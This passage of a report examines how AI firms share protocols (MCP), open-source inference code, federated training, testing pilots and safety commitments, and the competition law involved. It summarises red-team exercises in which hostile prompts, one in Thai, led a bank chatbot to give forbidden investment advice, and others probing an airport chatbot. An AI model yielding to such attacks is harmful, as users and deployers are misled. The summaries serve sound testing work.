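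The figure of 1,000 applies only if every application uses every tool. If each application used only five tools, developers would need 100 separate connectors, and the protocol would save 30. With three tools each, the protocol would take more work than it saved. A company that connects one application to 50 of its own tools also gains nothing. The large savings come from reuse between companies, for example when a database maker supports MCP once and its customers can then use the database with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

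Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the parts. The host is the AI application that a person uses. A server is a program that gives access to a tool or a source of data. For each server, the host runs a separate client, which carries messages back and forth. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant for last month's sales in Kenya:

1. The client asks the sales database's server which versions of the protocol it supports and what tools it has.
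2. The model chooses the search tool and fills in the country and the month.
3. The client sends the server a request with the tool's name and these details.
4. If the server needs more information, such as which currency to use, it replies with a question. The client gets an answer and sends the request again with the answer attached.
5. The server runs the search and returns the figures, which the host passes to the model.

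The server receives the search but not the rest of the conversation, and it can't see what other servers are doing. This separation protects the user only if the host works properly, because the host enforces it and prompts the user for consent.

Until July 2026, MCP was awkward to run on many machines at once. A client had to open a session, and the machine that opened it kept the session details in memory, so later requests had to go back to that machine even if others were idle. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes how the company hit this problem on its own cloud and set up a working group with Hugging Face and others to solve it. Since the revision of 28 July, each request has carried everything a server needs, so any machine can answer it. However, as @IT points out, an application that needs information from an earlier request now has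 to keep track of it.

Companies have taken up the protocol quickly. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), counted more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with just over 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. Actual use is a better measure, and ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The Foundation doesn't give the January number, and OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find in the same months.

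There is much less evidence of how much all this saves. @IT reports that Pinterest estimates its MCP tools handle about 66,000 calls and save about 7,000 hours of work a month, which comes to a little over six minutes per call. But this estimate reflects the value of having AI tools at all, and the saving from using one protocol instead of many connectors would be smaller.

Some developers also found they could do without MCP. According to Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, an AI agent that can run terminal commands could do most of the same things more flexibly. He came back to MCP partly for safety. An agent with a fixed list of tools is easier to audit and control than one with a terminal and internet access, which can do almost anything, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

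### Who controls the protocol

A company might hesitate to build its products around a competitor's protocol, because the competitor could later change it to suit itself. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many widely used open-source projects. According to the protocol's own blog, the Agentic AI Foundation's board would decide on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers would keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

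The Stack reported that eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google and Microsoft, had each paid $350,000 for a say in the Foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. These companies cannot order changes to MCP, but they can help decide which other projects get support.

The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in February 2026, including Huawei and Lenovo from China and Hitachi from Japan (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By October it had 305, and the new members included China's Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, it brings together companies from the United States and China. Membership suggests activity but doesn't prove it, since a company can pay its fee and contribute nothing.

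Rivals probably find it easier to share protocols than safety findings because they compete on their models and much less on how those models connect to other software. Anthropic loses little when ChatGPT can reach a database through MCP, and it gains when the database maker's work also serves Claude. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the shared upside is high and nobody gains much by exploiting the others.

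### DeepSeek's code in other companies' software

Companies can also share code across borders without any agreement between them. On 24 February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) began to publish parts of the software behind its online service, and promised to release one package a day for five days.

Several of them concern mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves a lot of computation, but the experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange data constantly, and chips with heavily used experts get more work than the rest. DeepSeek's DeepEP package speeds up the exchange between chips, and EPLB spreads the heavily used experts more evenly. A third package, DeepGEMM, speeds up the multiplications that take up most of the computing time.

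Ten weeks later SGLang, a free program for running language models, supported all three. LMSYS, a non-profit research group that grew out of the University of California, Berkeley, published the results in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). On 96 Nvidia H100 chips, SGLang produced 22,300 output tokens a second for every eight chips, up to five times the output of a simpler way of dividing the model between the same chips.

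At that speed, eight chips produce about 80 million tokens an hour. If they cost $16 an hour to rent, a million tokens cost 20 cents, compared with $1 at a fifth of the speed. These figures exclude the cost of processing the prompts, which SGLang did on separate chips. But "up to five times" is a best case, and SGLang's developers added improvements of their own, so only part of the speedup came from DeepSeek's code.

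By September 2025 SGLang's output per chip had risen by a further factor of 4.8, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). Most of that gain came with newer Nvidia hardware. With the older, more precise number formats, the new system produced 9,087 tokens a second per chip, about 3.3 times the H100 figure. Less precise formats raised this by another 47%. Even the 3.3-fold gain reflects both better chips and better software, so it is a poor measure of the value of published code.

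Outsiders have also improved on DeepSeek's design. Waterfill assigns the work of the shared expert, which processes every token, to the least busy chips. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) measured a gain of 1.5% to 4.7% in total speed. This is much smaller than the gains of 2025, but a company that spends $100 million a year on running models could save a few million dollars. DeepSeek can use the method too, because SGLang is open source.

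The clearest evidence of reuse across borders comes from vLLM, another free program for running models, which includes DeepEP and DeepSeek-style load balancing and turns on DeepGEMM by default. Meta, LinkedIn, Red Hat and the French developer Mistral all use vLLM in production, despite political objections to Chinese models and code. Some of them may run models that need none of DeepSeek's packages, so their use of vLLM shows how widely the code is distributed but doesn't measure how much each company has saved.

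When computing becomes cheaper, a developer may use the savings to serve more users instead of adding safeguards. The published code also works just as well for someone who has removed a model's safeguards.

### What MLPerf can show about the whole industry

MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety test, is better known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. The quality target stops a company from winning by training a worse model faster. MLCommons also publishes the code that companies used, so competitors can study the fastest companies' methods.

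Results have improved quickly. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reported that, on two tests of generative AI, speeds had risen faster than Moore's Law predicts. (Moore's Law is the old rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

A headline record can mix several kinds of progress. In that round NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, in 10 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as the best earlier result with the same generation of chips. But it had used 5,120 chips. With 2,560, about as many as in the previous round's comparable entry, training took 18.79 minutes. The improvement therefore breaks down as follows:

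2.7 ≈ 1.42 (better performance per chip) × 1.88 (twice as many chips).

Only the 42% improvement makes training cheaper. Doubling the number of chips finished the job sooner but used slightly more total chip time. Since the chips were of the same generation, the improvement came mostly from software and lower-precision number formats, knowledge that companies can share.

MLPerf can't show whether companies passed improvements on to each other. Each company might have found the same improvement alone, and there is no group of companies without access to published research to compare them with. The tests also change, which makes it harder to follow progress over many years. In June 2026, MLCommons added two new ones to keep up with the industry (MLCommons, 2026). The suite now includes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model, and American chip makers compete on how well they can train it. Nvidia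 ran it on 8,192 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*.

The companies that enter also choose what to show. In the April 2026 round of tests for running trained models, Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different systems and emphasised different measures, and the results were only partly comparable, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. A bank also can't tell from a record training time what a system will cost per customer request or how often it will break down.

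### How ten drug companies trained models together

Drug companies have decades of results from experiments on how chemical compounds affect proteins and cells, and they treat these results as trade secrets because patents don't yet cover most of them. In a three-year project called MELLODDY, ten companies, including Britain's AstraZeneca, Germany's Bayer and America's Amgen, used their results to train models together without pooling the data. The models predict whether a compound is likely to work or to be toxic, which helps chemists decide which compounds to make and test.

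MELLODDY relied on federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe the design. All ten companies shared one part of the model, the trunk, which learned to represent compounds in general. Each company also had a private part, the head, which turned that representation into predictions about its own experiments. Training went like this:

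1. Each company used common software to turn its compounds into strings of numbers, and removed the names of its experiments.
2. It ran the current model on a batch of its data and calculated how the trunk and its own head should change.
3. It disguised the changes to the trunk with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
4. The server added up all ten sets of changes and sent back the total.
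5. Each company updated its copy of the trunk, updated its head privately and moved on to the next batch.

The random numbers cancel out in the total. Suppose company A has to send a 4 and company B a 7. They agree on a random number, 100, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 104 and −93, which still add up to 11 but don't reveal either company's original number. MELLODDY added a second mask that only the companies could remove, which hid the total from the server too.

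These precautions were necessary because someone who saw one company's undisguised changes could tell with over 90% accuracy whether it had trained on a particular compound, which might reveal what drug it was working on. Even with the disguise, a participant could sometimes find out that somebody had used a compound, though not who. If one company left, the others might work out its secrets by comparing the totals before and after, so Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups.

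An outside firm checked the platform's security, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to the code. Computing for the third and largest round cost $1.189 million, or about $119,000 for each of the ten companies, plus staff time. A mistake by one company could create extra work for the other nine.

All ten companies got better models. MELLODDY measured each improvement as a share of the gap between the score of a company's own model and a perfect score, so a gain of 4% on a score of 0.6 closes 4% of the remaining 0.4, which gives 0.616. The starting scores in the table come from a 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

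| Prediction | Score of a company's own model (1 is perfect) | Typical gain | Score after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a compound is active | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% | 0.616 to 0.808 |
| How strong its effect is | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2% | 0.314 to 0.412 |

The joint models could also make confident predictions about a wider range of compounds. Oldenhof and colleagues report a gain of about 10%, the 2026 review reports 12%, and *Paper comment* (2023), a chemist's blog post about the project, reports 5.5%, so the three probably used different scales. At 5.5%, a company with a million candidate compounds would get usable predictions for another 55,000. *Paper comment* cautions that most of these predictions would be that a compound does nothing, which is still useful if it saves a laboratory test.

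The gains are small, but the comparison is unusually good. Each company tested the joint model against one it had trained on its own data, so a selection effect cannot explain the difference. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2022) found markedly larger gains for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Companies may have more to learn from each other on safety tests because they often buy standard ones from the same contractors. More data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

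The models made better predictions, but nobody yet knows whether those predictions led to better drugs. The companies said they intended to use the models in their own research. Others have since taken up the approach. Eli Lilly lets outside companies use some of its models if they help train the models on their own data, and five companies are running a pilot on antibodies and similar drugs, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

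Frontier developers could use the same method to train a shared jailbreak detector while keeping their users' conversations private. They would first have to agree on how to label the data, for which the drug companies had a joint manual. AI developers don't yet agree on what counts as an incident. Free-riders would also be hard to catch, because the masking that protects each company's secrets hides how much its data contributed.

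### What a chip consortium did to research budgets

The MELLODDY companies shared what they had already learned. Companies can also pay for new research together, but they may then do less of their own. In 1987, when Japanese chip makers were gaining market share, 14 US companies set up a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The US government paid about half of SEMATECH's budget, which was roughly $200 million a year. More than half of the consortium's technical staff were on loan from member companies, and executives considered this personal contact the easiest way to pass on what SEMATECH learned.

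SEMATECH was a national rather than cross-border project. It admitted only US-owned firms and turned down an American subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. Its fees also favoured large members. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% and one with sales of $5 billion would have paid 0.3%.

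Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, examined how joining SEMATECH affected a company's total research spending, including its payments to the consortium. Members might spend less if sharing let them stop duplicating each other's work, or more if the consortium committed them to research that benefits the whole industry but that each would rather leave to others.

They compared members with other US chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's age, its usual level of spending and the ups and downs of the industry. Membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. At 1.4 points, the members in the sample spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, which cut the industry's research spending by 9%.

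A later history, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems too harsh, because each of the four main estimates is more than two and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually accept about two. A bigger weakness is that the sample included only six of the 14 members, and a selection effect might explain part of the result.

It is also unclear whether the cut was beneficial. Irwin and Klenow interpret it as greater efficiency, with members getting the same knowledge for less money. Intel believed that it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for payments of about $17 million a year. But members might have learned less as well as spent less. Productivity figures varied too much from year to year to show which explanation was right.

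If AI companies pooled their safety research, they could spend less while safety either improved or declined, as in Gordon and colleagues' model. Outsiders would need to know how well the resulting models resist attack before concluding that a budget cut was a saving.

### One flaw in a shared component

Companies that use the same component share its flaws. Suppose any connector has a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. Of 1,000 separate connectors, about ten would be flawed, and each would expose one link between an application and a tool. If all 1,000 links depend on a single connector, there is a 1% chance that every link is exposed at once. The average is ten links a year in both cases, but sharing a connector makes a widespread failure much more likely. More people check a popular component, which should lower the 1%, but attackers also have more reason to study it.

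Four developers had incidents in 2026 during tests from one supplier, so the problem extends beyond software. MCP also had a case that year, involving a login feature that let servers automatically register AI applications they had never dealt with before. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined 119 MCP servers with logins and found faults in this feature on 96.6% of them, and at least one fault of some kind on every server. The researchers told the operators, and nine of the flaws were entered in the public register of known vulnerabilities, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, which draws on material from a German company that makes MCP software.

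People at several organisations were already working on MCP's logins. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had scheduled a Microsoft engineer to speak at an April conference about a related attack and how to prevent it. The Fudan study probably didn't prompt the protocol's July revision, since Willison dates the revision's draft to 21 May, the day the study came out.

The final version began to phase out the faulty feature in favour of a safer one, and added a check against the kind of attack the Microsoft engineer had described. The official software libraries for four programming languages supported it on the day of its release. A small group of experts worked out the repair once, and thousands of developers could get most of it by updating a library, which is the main advantage of shared maintenance. The protocol's openness also helped, because a Chinese university could look for faults in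 an American company's invention without asking permission.

Publishing a fix to MCP is quicker than getting everyone to install it. Old and new versions now run side by side, and a server keeps its old faults until its operator updates it. Some operators had also not taken basic precautions. Of the 7,973 MCP servers that the Fudan researchers could reach over the internet, 3,233 required no login, so anyone who found them could use their tools.

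## Passing on deployment experience

Developers can fix a shared protocol once and send the fix to everyone in an update. A hospital that learns to run an AI system well has more trouble passing on what it learned, because much of it applies only to that hospital. If a bank hears that the hospital's chatbot gave wrong answers until staff rewrote the instructions, the bank still doesn't know whether a similar change would help its own chatbot.

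### Why one firm's lessons may not fit another

When companies deploy a model, they usually connect it to their own documents, add instructions and filters, and decide who checks its answers. Resaro, a firm that tests AI applications, reported in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail tests for made-up facts depending on how it was prompted and the subject. A bank therefore learns little from hearing that a model passed elsewhere.

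The task determines which mistakes matter. If a summary of a colonoscopy gives the wrong number of polyps, it may be useless even if everything else is right, but a standard measure of completeness might count this as one error among many. The harm also depends on whether the user can catch the mistake. A bank employee who reads an AI-written email before sending it may notice a false claim about an investment, but a traveller who gets the wrong bus stop from a chatbot will probably go there.

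A company can also misjudge how safe its system is if it tests in only one language. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes a test of a chatbot that answers staff questions about insurance and benefits at the technology arm of KASIKORNBANK, a Thai bank. Staff write to it in Thai, English, a mixture of both, and Thai spelled with Roman letters. Vulcan, an AI security firm, ran 1,276 attacks that combined 11 threats, 29 techniques and these four ways of writing. Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, and one request in Thai got the chatbot to name shares to buy, although it was not supposed to give investment advice.

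Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because the chatbot didn't fully understand them. Suppose 10% of the attacks that a chatbot understands succeed. If it understands every attack in Thai script, 10% of those attacks succeed. If it understands only half of the attacks in romanised Thai, 5% succeed, and its safeguards look twice as good. If the company switched to a model that understood romanised Thai perfectly, the rate could rise to 10% without any change to the safeguards.

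Firms can pass on what they learn in several ways, and each loses something:

| Form | What the recipient gets | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written guide | General advice that any firm can read | How the advice applies to its own system |
| Joint trial | An outside specialist who works on its own system | Findings from other trials, unless the participants publish them |
| Published account of practice | Another company's description of what it does | Failures that the company would rather not mention |

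### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to run joint trials. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that deploy generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The deployers' applications served ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology.

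Some organisations found their own partners, and the Foundation found partners for others. Each application had to be in use or about to be, and the tester had to come from outside the organisations that built and deployed it. Testers examined the whole application instead of just the model. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which was manageable for a medium-sized company.

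The trial at Singapore's Changi Airport paired a local deployer with two foreign testers. The airport's operator runs a chatbot called AskMax, which answers travellers' questions about matters such as check-in, shops and transport. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) sets out what they did:

1. The operator chose the risks that worried it most: harmful content, made-up facts and over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate question that the chatbot has the information to answer.
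2. PRISM Eval, from Paris, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of the chatbot. An AI judge scored the answers from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and anything from 3 upwards counted as a failure.
3. Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic. An AI judge split the chatbot's answers into separate claims and checked each one against the airport's own information.
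4. PRISM Eval's plan was to measure the chatbot, let the operator improve it, and then measure it again.

The published case study does not include before-and-after scores or describe any improvement. Such scores would have been better evidence than most sharing schemes produce. IMDA and the Foundation had decided not to ask any participant for its test results, which probably made companies more willing to join. Even with the scores, outsiders would struggle to judge the results, because there is no accepted standard for how well a public chatbot should resist attack.

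The change visible to outsiders is in the testing. Guardrails AI and the operator switched priorities halfway through, after they saw recurring patterns in the simulated conversations. They also needed three or four rounds of adjustment before the AI judges' decisions matched what the operator wanted.

### What the participants learned

Ready-made benchmarks were little help. Testers used them for only five of the 17 applications, mainly to check for general risks such as toxic content, and 13 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

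Some lessons do seem to transfer. Changi General Hospital uses an AI application to summarise colonoscopy reports and recommend follow-up care based on US guidelines. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consultancy SoftServe compared the application's output on about 100 anonymised reports with answers that medical experts had approved. SoftServe checked the extracted facts and the final recommendation separately.

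Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because the remaining facts led to the same advice. A tester who looked only at recommendations would have missed the mistake, which might have changed the advice for the next patient. A bank that uses AI to assess loans could have the same problem, so it could learn from the hospital without medical expertise.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which can't reveal rare failures. If 300 tests produce no failures, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could get 100 wrong.

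Guides can also spread mistakes. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. But the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent tests is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 tests. A company that relied on the published figure would run about a ninth of the tests it needed.

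### After the pilot

In July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. That total seems to include the original 17, because the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

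Three deployers took part again: Changi General Hospital, the IT company NCS and the software company Fourtitude. They probably found the first round useful. But each had a different tester the second time, and the hospital and NCS brought different applications, so their return can't show whether the original applications improved.

Testing firms may spread experience better than reports do. Guardrails AI tested the airport's chatbot in 2025 and a chatbot for the hospital's junior doctors in 2026, so the hospital could benefit from what Guardrails AI had learned at the airport even if nobody published it. But testing firms make their living from this knowledge, and some didn't want the pilot's report to reveal too much about their methods.

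IMDA also turned the lessons into a guide, the Starter Kit, which covers made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. Vulcan based its test of the Thai chatbot on the kit. According to IMDA, a team at CREX, whose platform produces emissions figures, adopted the kit's guidance to formalise its own approach. Both companies used the kit, but neither case shows that the product became safer.

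Singapore has since proposed an international standard for testing generative AI that builds on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. In May 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Pilot participants had asked for both standards and accreditation.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

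Companies can also publish accounts of their own practice. In 2023 the G7, under Japan's presidency, produced the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu and NTT from Japan.

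The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations. Many were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Large technology companies tended to be further ahead, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. Apart from some of the large companies, few organisations used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content.

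Part of the difference may lie in how companies answered. A vague answer to an open-ended question can reflect poor practices or a cautious legal department. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, recommended changes for later rounds, including tighter guidance to make reports comparable and more information about whether companies had done what they described. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists.

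Filling in the questionnaire may still be useful. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that companies benefited internally as well as externally from documenting their practices. For example, a company that has to explain who can stop a release may discover that its departments disagree.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, and organisations can now submit reports at any time. The OECD wants the new version to attract a wider range of organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones (OECD, 2026). But its analysis covers only the first round, so it provides a baseline but no evidence of change.

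Wider participation could also make progress harder to see. Suppose 20 companies raise their average score for risk management from 50% to 60%, while 20 newcomers average 30%. The overall average falls from 50% to 45% even though the original companies improved. A fair comparison would follow the same companies and ask them the same questions each time.

### Project MindForge

Banks that share a regulator have an extra reason to work out good practice together. In Project MindForge, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, brought competing banks together with their technology suppliers. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* lists DBS, OCBC, United Overseas Bank (UOB), Standard Chartered, Citi Singapore and HSBC among the members of the first phase, along with Google Cloud, Microsoft and Accenture. The members produced a risk framework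 for generative AI and a list of the components a company needs to run it, whichever supplier it uses.

The second phase added insurers and asset managers. In March 2026 its 24 firms completed an AI risk management toolkit that includes a detailed handbook and case studies, according to FF News. Yeo (2026) reported in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* that the case studies describe the experience of DBS and other firms. The cases make up for one weakness of written guides by showing readers how a real bank applied a general rule.

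The case studies describe what firms had already done, so they don't show whether anyone has used the toolkit. Some of the experience may have come from Singapore's other programme, the Assurance Pilot, in which UOB and Standard Chartered both had applications tested. The guidance could also spread abroad within HSBC and Standard Chartered, which have their headquarters in London, and Citi, which has its headquarters in New York.

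A regulator's involvement may do more than the guidance itself to get banks to act. One of the handbooks, written for executives, is meant to help firms carry out AI risk guidelines that MAS had proposed, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. If banks later improve, it will be hard to tell whether that is because they learned from each other or because they expected an inspection. MAS also planned a working group on AI risk management, which could ask firms which parts of the toolkit they had applied and what changed as a result.

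### The promises made in India

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, frontier developers and Indian AI companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, and to improve how they test AI in different languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes these promises as safety commitments. The Indian participants included Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

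The promise about usage is fairly easy to check because, like the Seoul commitments, it has a deliverable and a deadline. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* says companies should publish their findings by the next summit and are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. Switzerland is due to host that summit in 2027, so it is too early to call the promise broken.

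Some of this work had started before the promise. Anthropic began publishing analyses of how people use Claude in February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Further reports from these two companies would therefore be weak evidence that the summit changed anything. A first report from another company would be stronger evidence.

Usage findings are also a limited way to share deployment experience. They are intended to help policymakers understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. If a developer reports that 10% of conversations concern health, a hospital learns that there is demand but not which answers were wrong or how anyone corrected them.

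*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the other promise as a clear but nonbinding requirement to test models in more languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cited the promise in July, when there was still a lot left to do. Most safety benchmarks that cover several languages include between 10 and 20, out of more than 7,000 spoken worldwide. Tests of whether models can help with advanced cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction were especially concentrated in English.

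The Frontier Model Forum recommends that native speakers with expert knowledge write the tests, because translations can miss dangers that have no English equivalent. It also advises companies to check AI judges separately in each language. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with public bodies from Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The AI judges differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu.

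The Forum's written advice is useful, but it doesn't show how much testing its members do. A better measure would be how many languages each developer tests a model in before release, and how often a poor result in one of them leads to a change.

### A comparison that would measure outcomes

The Starter Kit has some documented users, but the rest of the evidence from these programmes is mostly of activity: tests, handbooks, reports and promises. The Sandbox is best placed to go further because it already brings deployers and testers together.

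It could recruit 90 companies with similar chatbots and assign them to three groups by lot, which would prevent a selection effect. All of them would get the Starter Kit. Companies in the second group would also work with a tester, and those in the third would have a tester who had read the confidential findings from earlier trials. Before the trial and six months later, reviewers who didn't know the groups would check 1,000 randomly chosen real conversations from each chatbot, in whatever languages customers used. The results might look like this:

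| Group | Serious errors before | Serious errors after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter Kit only | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Starter Kit and tester | 6% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |
| Starter Kit, tester and earlier findings | 6% | 3% | 3 points |

In this example, having a tester reduces errors by an extra 1.5 percentage points, and other companies' experience reduces them by another 0.5. Without the third group, the Sandbox's organisers could mistake the tester's own skill for a benefit of sharing.

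The 0.5-point effect would be hard to detect. If improvements typically varied by about 2 points between companies, detecting it would take about 250 companies in each group, compared with roughly 30 for the 1.5-point effect. The Sandbox has tested only 30 applications in total. It could learn more from a small trial by checking for the specific faults in the earlier findings, where a warning should make the most difference.

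IMDA and the Foundation would also have to start collecting results, which they have avoided so far. They could ask the reviewers to send only each group's average, so no company would have to reveal how its own chatbot performed.

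## What competition law lets rivals share

Reporting only group averages would also make companies' lawyers more comfortable. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is meant to keep companies competing on price, quality and innovation, so regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange details of their businesses.

Rivals may cooperate when this does not restrict competition, or when the benefits outweigh the harm. The main US provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the good effects on competition against the bad.

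A company that decides alone to delay a model does not break section 1, which applies only to agreements. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, but states, customers and competitors can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the loss. An assurance from one agency therefore removes only part of the risk.

### From shared jailbreaks to agreed delays

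The order in the table follows Felstead's analysis of US law, though the labels for each level of risk are judgements.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low | The information is technical and helps each company improve its product |
| Write and run common tests | Low to moderate | Tests can improve products, but they can also reveal a rival's plans or shut a rival out |
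| Exchange release dates, prices or product plans | High | A company can compete less hard once it knows what the others will do |
| Agree to delay or limit models | Highest | Customers get less, and courts may refuse to consider the benefits |

Felstead expects that courts would uphold most joint testing and incident sharing. But a message that shares technical data can also reveal business plans. If company A tells company B that a jailbreak worked in 30 of 50 attempts, it is sharing technical data. If it adds that it will postpone its next model until March, B also learns that it can relax its own schedule. A's lawyers can delete the mention of the delay. Keeping A's plans from B is harder if B is testing A's unreleased model, because B may be able to infer them from what the model can do.

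Companies can also use a common standard against a competitor. In the early 1970s an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped run the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft an inquiry to the committee, and its reply cast doubt on the safety of a newcomer's device. His company then used the reply to discourage the newcomer's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society itself liable. The proposed Standards Authority would need rules to stop its founders from using its standards against smaller developers in the same way.

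For agreed delays, the legal risk depends on how companies arrange them. Felstead examines four versions that Alaga and Schuett set out in a 2023 paper:

1. Each company decides alone whether to pause. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
2. Companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. A court could condemn this automatically as a limit on output.
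3. Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, and all of them pause if one company's model fails. The effect is similar, but an independent auditor with fixed criteria might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
4. A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break antitrust law.

Even a court that weighed the benefits might not count safety among them. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would probably have to show that a pause gave customers a better product, and arguing that racing is dangerous might not be enough.

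Courts have reason to be wary of technical cooperation because companies have used it to hold back safer products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had used an agreement to share pollution-control technology as cover for delaying its use in cars. The companies settled that year.

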